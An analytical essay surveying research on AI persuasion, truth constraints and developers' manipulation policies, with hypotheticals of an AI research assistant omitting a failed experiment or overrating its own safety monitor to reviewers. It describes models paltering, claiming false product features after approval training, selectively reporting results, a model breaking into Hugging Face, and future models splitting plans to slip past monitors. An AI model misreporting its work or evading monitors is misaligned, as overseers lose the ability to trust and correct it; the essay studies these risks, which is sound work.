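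The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were also not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of ones it can state accurately.

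If errors are a by-product, a developer could in principle remove them and keep the useful density. Some evidence supports this, since training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without detectably changing their persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that instructing models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

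Less encouragingly, the revised version of the 2026 paper reports that readers could not spot the inaccurate claims. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If readers respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, more information will make them readier to accept a position without making them better at telling correct positions from incorrect ones. Neither study can confirm this with d′ and c, because questions such as whether Britain should keep its monarchy have no ground truth.

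*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved people toward a political position when told to argue for it, but ordinary informational conversations did not detectably move people toward the model's own leanings. So a model that supplies facts doesn't necessarily persuade people of its views, though the result doesn't show whether people judged the issues any better afterwards.

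### Seven newer models

The link between facts and persuasion varies by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from late 2025 or shortly before, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models discussed the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. They followed either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the share of people who took the model's side.

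| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for the two GPT models is better supported, because it appeared in both experiments. Averaged over all models, the information prompt gave no advantage. Overall, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the August experiment, all four models were more persuasive than a campaign video on the tuition issue.

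Chen, Kalla and Le looked for reasons by having GPT-5.2 rate how much 4,790 conversations used each of ten strategies. Heavier use of named sources and numbers had no detectable association with a change of opinion. Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, had the strongest association. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since a conversation can contain many factual claims with few sources or statistics. The change of opinion may also have led to the strategy, because a chatbot might suggest a phone call only after the user has been persuaded.

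Conversations in which the model acknowledged uncertainty or tradeoffs changed people's minds less. If the acknowledgments caused this, training a model to persuade would teach it to leave them out. A clear explanation of an alignment proposal needs them, because readers can't judge the proposal without knowing where the evidence is thin. A reviewer could easily miss the omission, since the text would be shorter and easier to read.

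In the November experiment, each model argued against whatever the participant already believed, and all four models shifted people's views in both directions. Compared with people who had no such conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 20.9% of people when it argued for the policies and 11.9% when it argued against them. Because the models can persuade people of either side, their persuasiveness gives a listener little help in working out which side is right.

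### Why the effect is hard to find outside experiments

Any campaign can buy AI persuaders this good, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that their success in experiments has not carried over to the real world. American campaigns did experiment with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

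The best evidence for Tadepalli's view is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

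Simon makes a similar point about attention, which he thinks is harder to get than agreement. Political scientists have long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into these two steps. Simon reports that its estimate, including the cost of reaching people, was $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is smaller than one might expect, given that the AI itself costs almost nothing to run.

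Persuasive effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after about five to ten months. Opinions had largely drifted back for both AI and human persuaders, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

Tadepalli argues that persuasion is a rare fuzzy skill that researchers can test both in experiments and in the world, so its failure to carry over from one to the other may be a warning about other fuzzy tasks, including AI research. But the 21 points suggest that the skill carries over fairly well once someone sits down to talk. The problem outside the laboratory may be delivering the message, which would be little evidence about whether AI systems can do research.

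### A reader who has asked for the explanation

Across a whole population, the effect of a persuader is roughly

average effect = share of people who take the message in × effect on those who do.

If a conversation moves people by 21 points but only 5% of them ever have one, average opinion moves by about 1 point. A researcher who has asked an AI system to explain its proposal and means to read the answer is almost certain to see the message, so the system already has the attention that Simon considers the hard part. The system also doesn't need to reach millions of people, since a few reviewers may decide whether a company adopts a safety method. Persuasive effects can fade, but this does little to protect reviewers, because they might approve a proposal the same afternoon, whereas a voter may have months to drift back to her old opinion.

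Other limits on the AI's advantage may still help her. Its lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed. She may also be reading a document instead of chatting. In the 2025 study, a 200-word message moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it at least 3 points more. She can also take longer than the 14 minutes participants typically spent, if her employer gives her the time.

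A safety researcher may, however, have no opinion yet on a new technical proposal, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial often didn't. Knowing that she is dealing with an AI might not make her more careful. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), all participants talked to a language model, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. The topics were everyday ones, such as the best time to exercise, and a safety researcher has better reasons to object. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

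None of these experiments tested experts on technical claims with known answers, so we can only guess how large the effect would be on such readers. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages was the only measure that removed its lead over skilled people. A company could easily impose the same limit on its research agents, but this would also cut useful information, a drawback shared by Kenton and colleagues' word limit for their AI critic.

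## Requiring true statements: the conspiracy belief experiments

Costello and colleagues tested an instruction to use only accurate statements, which is a more selective limit than a cap on length. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory.

Each participant chose a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the Moon landings were a hoax, and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned an AI model to argue for or against the theory. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again.

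The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 to 14 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by a similar amount when it argued against it. The standard safeguards did not stop GPT-4o from promoting the theories. However, very large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against their theory.

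People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterward. This may be partly because invented evidence is always new to the reader, while many people already know the official account.

The researchers then corrected what the AI had told these participants. A message explained that the AI might have used false information, and a new copy of GPT-4o, given the full transcript and the first model's instructions, rebutted the first model's false claims. Belief typically fell below where it had started. But the correction began with researchers telling participants they had probably been misled, and nobody is in a position to tell a reviewer this about a new proposal. This kind of correction would also have little to rebut if all the claims were true.

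In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory affected these posts much more than hearing the case for it, which had little effect. People may hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in public because it could hurt their reputation, but a reviewer has less reason to hesitate before approving a safety proposal that looks respectable.

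### What the truth constraint changed

The third experiment repeated the second, but the instructions no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and required it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Belief now rose by only 4.55 points when the model argued for the theory, but still fell by about 11 points when it argued against it. If an AI system were equally likely to argue either side, average belief in the theories would hardly change without this truth constraint and would fall by about 3 points with it.

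This is the best evidence so far that a developer can weaken persuasion toward falsehood without weakening honest explanation. But the researchers did not preregister the third experiment separately, and they compared it with experiments on other people, who were about 11 years older on average. Arguing against the theories had a similar effect across the experiments, which suggests that the age difference didn't matter much. The new instructions both withdrew the model's permission to lie and told it to be truthful. No group tested the first change alone, so it may account for part of the improvement.

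The experiments did not include a set of theories known to be true, such as the Watergate cover-up, so their results can't be used to calculate d′ or c. A model limited to accurate statements should be able to make a good case that the Watergate cover-up happened. Including true theories would show directly whether the constraint helps people tell them from false ones.

The first version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), describes the constraint in more detail. An AI fact-checker with web access scored the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100.

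| Model and instructions | Accuracy when arguing for the theory | Accuracy when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most safeguards, may invent evidence | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o, may invent evidence | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate statements only | 90 | 91 |

In about 15% of the conversations where the constrained model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really do so. It often began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Since belief rose by an average of 4.83 points across all conversations in this version of the paper, it must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%. The paper reports that the constraint reduced the persuasive effect by 58% to 67% in conversations where the model did promote the theory, but a rise of 8 points would mean a reduction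 of only about 30% to 40%.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the model changing sides. GPT-4o had no goal that depended on people believing the theories, but a model with a goal that depended on a proposal being accepted might follow the same instruction without changing sides.

### True statements that mislead

When the constrained model still promoted a theory, it relied mostly on true statements, and its claims were about as accurate as those of the model arguing the other side. It could emphasize suspicious facts, leave out their context, or pair two true claims to suggest a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that praises an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks.

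Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how far models slant true information when given a goal. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as choosing a health insurance plan, and gave 12 models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about each option. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with an aim, such as increasing enrollment.

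The models rarely left facts out. They included 99.6% of the unfavorable facts in neutral summaries and 98.5% in summaries written with a goal. But in the latter, all 12 models described the facts in more favorable terms, and 11 reliably moved favorable facts closer to the beginning. In one summary, a model described a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and a refusal to cover most care outside the insurer's network as a safety net for emergencies.

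Giannouris and colleagues reduced the slant with a stricter instruction, which told two small models to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. The shift toward favorable wording shrank by nearly two thirds in both models, but the researchers did not test whether readers then made better decisions. The models had only six facts to cover, all listed in the prompt. An AI agent that has done its own experiments has far more material and can choose which results to report.

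### The missing experiment

Suppose an AI system proposes a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags dishonest answers. The system has run five experiments to test it. In four of them, covering three kinds of model, the detector caught at least 90% of lies. In the fifth, the system trained a model to avoid being flagged, and afterwards the detector caught only 12%.

The write-up states that the detector caught at least 90% of lies in four experiments, worked on three kinds of model, and adds less than 1% to running costs. Every sentence is true, but the write-up leaves out the only experiment that tested the detector during training, which is when the company wants to use it.

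Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% estimate that the detector will keep working during training. The four successes shouldn't change her estimate, because the detector would have succeeded in those experiments either way. If a detector that keeps working during training has a 10% chance of failing a test like the fifth experiment, and one that doesn't has a 90% chance, the failure there should lower her estimate to 10%. But after she reads the write-up, her estimate is still 50%, or higher if she takes the four successes as a sign of general quality.

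A truth constraint would protect her better if she could question the system. If she asked whether any experiment had failed, the system would have to admit any failure or decline to answer. But she would have to think of asking, and in Anthropic's trial, where an honest agent steered experts by presenting one side, many never asked about the alternatives.

A company could instead require the system to report every experiment it ran and compare the report with the system's records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, show why the records matter. They studied two AI systems that carry out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper. In one test, they took five versions of a project and swapped the final test results so that the version with the worst results during development had the best final score. The AI Scientist v2, one of the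 two systems, chose to report that version 49% of the time, but never chose it before the swap. Selecting by the final score partly selects for luck, much as repeating training runs did in Epoch AI's test.

Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to look for this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The results below count a project as accepted when the auditor found no problem.

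| Auditor sees | Sound projects accepted | Flawed projects accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 75% | 68% | 0.21 | −0.57 |
| Paper, logs and code | 73% | 33% | 1.05 | −0.09 |

With the records, the auditor accepted fewer than half as many flawed projects as it did without them, and almost as many sound ones. It was still wrong in 30% of cases, and it was a 2025 model with detailed instructions about what to look for. A person given thousands of pages of logs might do worse, or might not read them.

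Records also can't show failures that happened elsewhere. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) points out that published research underreports failed experiments, and that AI systems trained on it have the same gap in their knowledge. A system could honestly report everything it knows about the lie detector and still omit another laboratory's failed test because that test was never published.

### When nobody knows what is true

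Many of the conspiracy theories were old and widely discussed, so GPT-4o's training data probably included most of the relevant facts, and the fact-checker could look claims up. The rise in accuracy under the constraint suggests that the model could often identify which of its claims were false. A fact-checker could compare the lie detector's reported results with the experiment logs, but it couldn't look up whether the detector will work on next year's model.

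*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for truthfulness standards, warns that any enforcement of them will make errors because nobody fully knows what is true. It recommends rules that aim only to prevent egregious falsehoods. Such rules would stop a system from inventing an experiment, but probably not from being too optimistic about what a real one implies. A stricter rule might just make proposals vaguer. For example, a reviewer learns nothing from "This detector may reduce deception" because it is true of almost any detector.

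Training for approval makes this gap more dangerous. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant built on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, before and after training it to satisfy users. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, the rate at which it claimed the product had that feature rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Measurements of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it still represented the products almost as accurately as before, but reported that information less truthfully.

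An instruction to be truthful may not hold up against such training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models were told to stay truthful, but after training they produced more harmful content, mostly misleading or inflammatory claims, in nine of ten comparisons. The increases were often small in absolute terms. The largest was a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's posts, while the other model's posts contained less disinformation after training. Still, a developer who rewards approval in training and asks for truth only in the prompt gives the model conflicting incentives.

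### Why refusal is a different remedy

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues again allowed models to invent evidence, this time using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. They describe GPT-5.2 as almost entirely refusing to promote the theories. It promoted them in 21.4% of conversations, argued against them in 62.5% and explicitly declined in 15.6%.

To refuse, a model must first recognize the conclusion it is asked to support as false or harmful, and it then withholds the good arguments along with the bad ones. This does little harm when the topic is a Moon landing hoax. But some participants chose the still-disputed theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and someone trying to judge that theory needs to hear the best honest case for it.

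A truth constraint applies to individual statements instead. The model may argue for any conclusion, but a false one should be harder to defend because much of the evidence for it would have to be invented. The model therefore doesn't have to identify the right side in advance, but it does have to distinguish real evidence from invented evidence.

Developers can test for refusal by making forbidden requests and counting how often the model complies. But a request to explain an alignment proposal isn't forbidden, and a system that believes in its own flawed proposal has no reason to refuse. Refusal would help more if a company asked the system to argue convincingly that a model was safe when the system had evidence that the model was unsafe. Even then, it would be more useful for the system to present that evidence, much as GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories it was told to promote.

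## How AI developers test for and limit manipulation

A model that makes only true statements can still frighten people, shame them or rush them into a decision. Google DeepMind tests for this kind of influence in experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine of these experiments, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About two thirds of the participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and the rest read printed arguments.

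The researchers take their central distinction from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024). The paper separates rational persuasion, which is open about its goal, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias.

On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it doesn't respect their right to decide for themselves. If it succeeds, it may also leave them worse off. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative methods, and efficacy, which is how much it changes people's beliefs or behavior.

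### Frequency and effect

Participants rated their position from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model and then rated their position again. They could then act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition or give up part of a bonus of about $3 for a cause. In the other experiments, they chose between a safe and a risky fund, or between a stronger supplement and one with fewer side effects. The funds, supplements and causes were invented.

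The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one condition, it had instructions to use specific manipulative methods. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information, so it resembled the agent in Anthropic's trial of expert analysts. The comparison group read cards that also favored one side, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided reading.

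To measure propensity, the researchers used an AI judge to look for eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They had checked the judge against human labels only for conversations about policy, so they report cue rates only for those conversations.

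The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. If cues occurred independently, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one in the first condition and 37% in the second.

This difference had surprisingly little effect on participants. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the investment experiments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not detectably better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. On supplements, it reversed more beliefs than the version given only a goal, which strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

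Although the experiments found no significant difference between the two versions, they could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Each condition had about 1,100 people per domain on average, and each measure of belief applied to only some of them. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Google's earlier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. That report found no evidence that the model was more effective at manipulation than its predecessor. But on one measure the estimated odds of a change of mind had more than doubled, and the estimates were too uncertain to settle the question.

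Individual cues also had mixed results. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those in which it disparaged others or cast doubt on people's surroundings were more likely to. No cue was reliably linked to behavior. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to fear or guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. Still, a developer can't assume that halving the number of cues would halve the model's influence.

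Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. Tests on the public may therefore be a poor guide to how safety researchers would respond to a technical argument.

### Whether a reviewer could use the distinction

Manipulation is fairly easy to tell from rational persuasion when a chatbot tries to make someone feel guilty about a political opinion, but harder in a technical memo. "Two other laboratories already use this method" could be pressure to conform or relevant evidence. "We have to decide before Friday" is false urgency only if the deadline is false. An argument about dangerous AI systems can hardly avoid mentioning frightening possibilities, and doing so isn't necessarily an appeal to fear. A judge needs to know the facts behind such sentences to label them correctly.

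The definition also requires manipulation to be deliberate, and reviewers usually cannot tell from a memo what its author intended. Leaving out a failed experiment fits the definition if the AI system does it to win approval, but not if it does so because it thinks the result is irrelevant. Omission isn't one of the eight cues, so although a reviewer could use the list to catch a crude attempt at pressure, a memo without any cues might still be badly misleading.

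### Deception, attachment and willingness to try

Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes three capabilities that the UK AI Security Institute studies. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing users to believe or do something, whether by fair means or not. Relationship-seeking is encouraging users to treat the system as a social partner.

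The third category covers effects that an analysis of arguments would miss. In one of the institute's trials, 3,500 people spent a month using AI systems that varied in how much they sought a relationship with the user. Participants came to want the AI's company more even as they enjoyed it less, and they grew most attached to the systems that sought a relationship moderately. They weren't reviewing research, but a researcher who works with the same assistant every day might also grow attached to it and check its work less carefully as a result.

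Gausen lists five ways to test for influence, from least to most demanding: checking whether models refuse harmful requests, simulating conversations, having expert testers attack the model, monitoring real use, and running randomized trials with people. Developers mostly rely on the first two because they can run them often. Only the trials measure how a model affects people under controlled conditions, which matters because the same argument may persuade one reader and not another.

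The test by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, is the kind that takes the fewest resources to run. It measures whether a model tries to persuade someone when told to, not whether the attempt works. FAR.AI created it because leading models that almost always refused to help with a crime would often agree to persuade someone else to commit one. Kowal and colleagues published these results in February 2026.

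| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly all |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or advocate undermining human control over AI, which earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro's result depended partly on the prompt and on how long the model reasoned. Its rate fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which presented the task as a study. In a separate comparison, the rate was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length. Rates for Google's models had also varied widely from one release to the next, so the table is a poor guide to newer models. It does show that developers can train a model to refuse nearly all such requests.

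### What Google's rules require

Testing limits a model only if someone has to act on the results. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls this level exploratory. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm at large scale. The definition gives no number for how large the change must be.

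Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, which can draw on test results and expert opinion. When a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually means more safeguards but can also mean moving the threshold. If the model reaches the critical level, Google must develop safeguards against misuse, test them and write a safety case. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before Google releases the model externally. The framework also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

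An analysis of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes it as an improvement that still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

The manipulation level in Google's framework covers only misuse, in which someone uses the model to harm others. Google requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. This part of the framework would therefore not cover an AI system that persuades Google's own researchers to adopt a flawed safety method.

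Another part does cover some internal use, for example when a model might be able to get around basic oversight or when AI has substantially accelerated AI development. Google must then assess the risks of high-risk internal uses too, and at the higher levels it must support the assessment with a safety case. This would at least make people examine an AI research assistant. But a safety case is an argument that someone has to judge, and if AI systems help write it, its reviewers face the same difficulty as readers of any other AI-written proposal.

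### OpenAI's rules, and Anthropic's

In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, which graded each from low to critical. The next version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three risks and omits persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company moved persuasion to other policies, including the Model Spec (written rules for how its models should behave), limits on political use and investigations of misuse. So no level of persuasive ability now triggers safeguards under the Preparedness Framework itself.

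OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds these reasons unconvincing. He thinks OpenAI treats the dangers of persuasion as ordinary and reversible, and he doubts they will stay so as models improve.

In May 2026, OpenAI returned to a related risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons such as biological agents, and loss of control over AI. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release.

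That is a reasonable view of influence operations and election interference, the document's main examples, because a campaign may consist of messages that each look harmless on their own. It is less helpful for a proposal that a few colleagues read once before making a decision.

OpenAI is now revising the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that two events led to the revision: an unreleased model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a model called Astra appeared to be approaching the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), discusses security, monitoring and alignment but does not mention persuasion, and gives no sign that persuasion will return to the tracked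 risks. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, so the April 2025 version appears to be the latest one published.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Akbulut and colleagues list Anthropic among the developers whose public documents mention harmful manipulation or related ideas. The Anthropic document they cite, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024), is a research article, so it doesn't show whether any level of persuasive ability would trigger safeguards.

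### An assistant that honestly overrates its own proposal

Suppose an AI research assistant at one of these companies designs a monitor that reads other agents' plans and blocks harmful ones. The monitor catches 188 of 200 staged attacks by current models. In a memo, the assistant reports every test, explains the method clearly and concludes that the monitor will catch at least 90% of attacks by next year's model. The assistant believes this, but it is wrong because next year's model will be able to split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, and the monitor will miss most of its attacks.

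A count of manipulative cues in the memo would find none. It isn't deceptive by the AI Security Institute's definition either, because the assistant isn't deliberately misinforming anyone. FAR.AI's test would also miss the problem, since a request to explain a safety proposal is harmless. OpenAI's new monitoring checks for signs such as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, none of which the assistant has done.

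A trial like Google's would show that an assistant influences reviewers, but not whether it misleads them. Suppose reviewers judge equal numbers of sound and flawed proposals, first from a short summary and then after a conversation with the assistant. The table shows two ways overall approval could rise from 40% to 60%.

| Reviewers see | Sound approved | Flawed approved | All approved | d′ | c |
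|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Assistant that informs them | 80% | 40% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Assistant that overrates its proposals | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |

The two assistants have the same effect on approval and make reviewers more lenient by about the same amount. But the first doubles reviewers' ability to tell sound proposals from flawed ones, while the second eliminates it. Google's efficacy measure could not distinguish the two assistants, because the choices it covered, about policies, funds and supplements, had no right answers. A company could repeat the trial with completed research whose results are available to the company but not to the assistant, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for other tests of AI research.

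A developer could also keep a record of the assistant's forecasts. If the assistant had given each of 20 earlier proposals a 90% chance of success, about 18 should have succeeded. If only 11 did, reviewers would have good reason to discount its next forecast, even without finding the mistake in the memo. The record would be less useful if the earlier proposals all concerned current models, since an assistant could forecast those results well and still be wrong about a model nobody has built yet.
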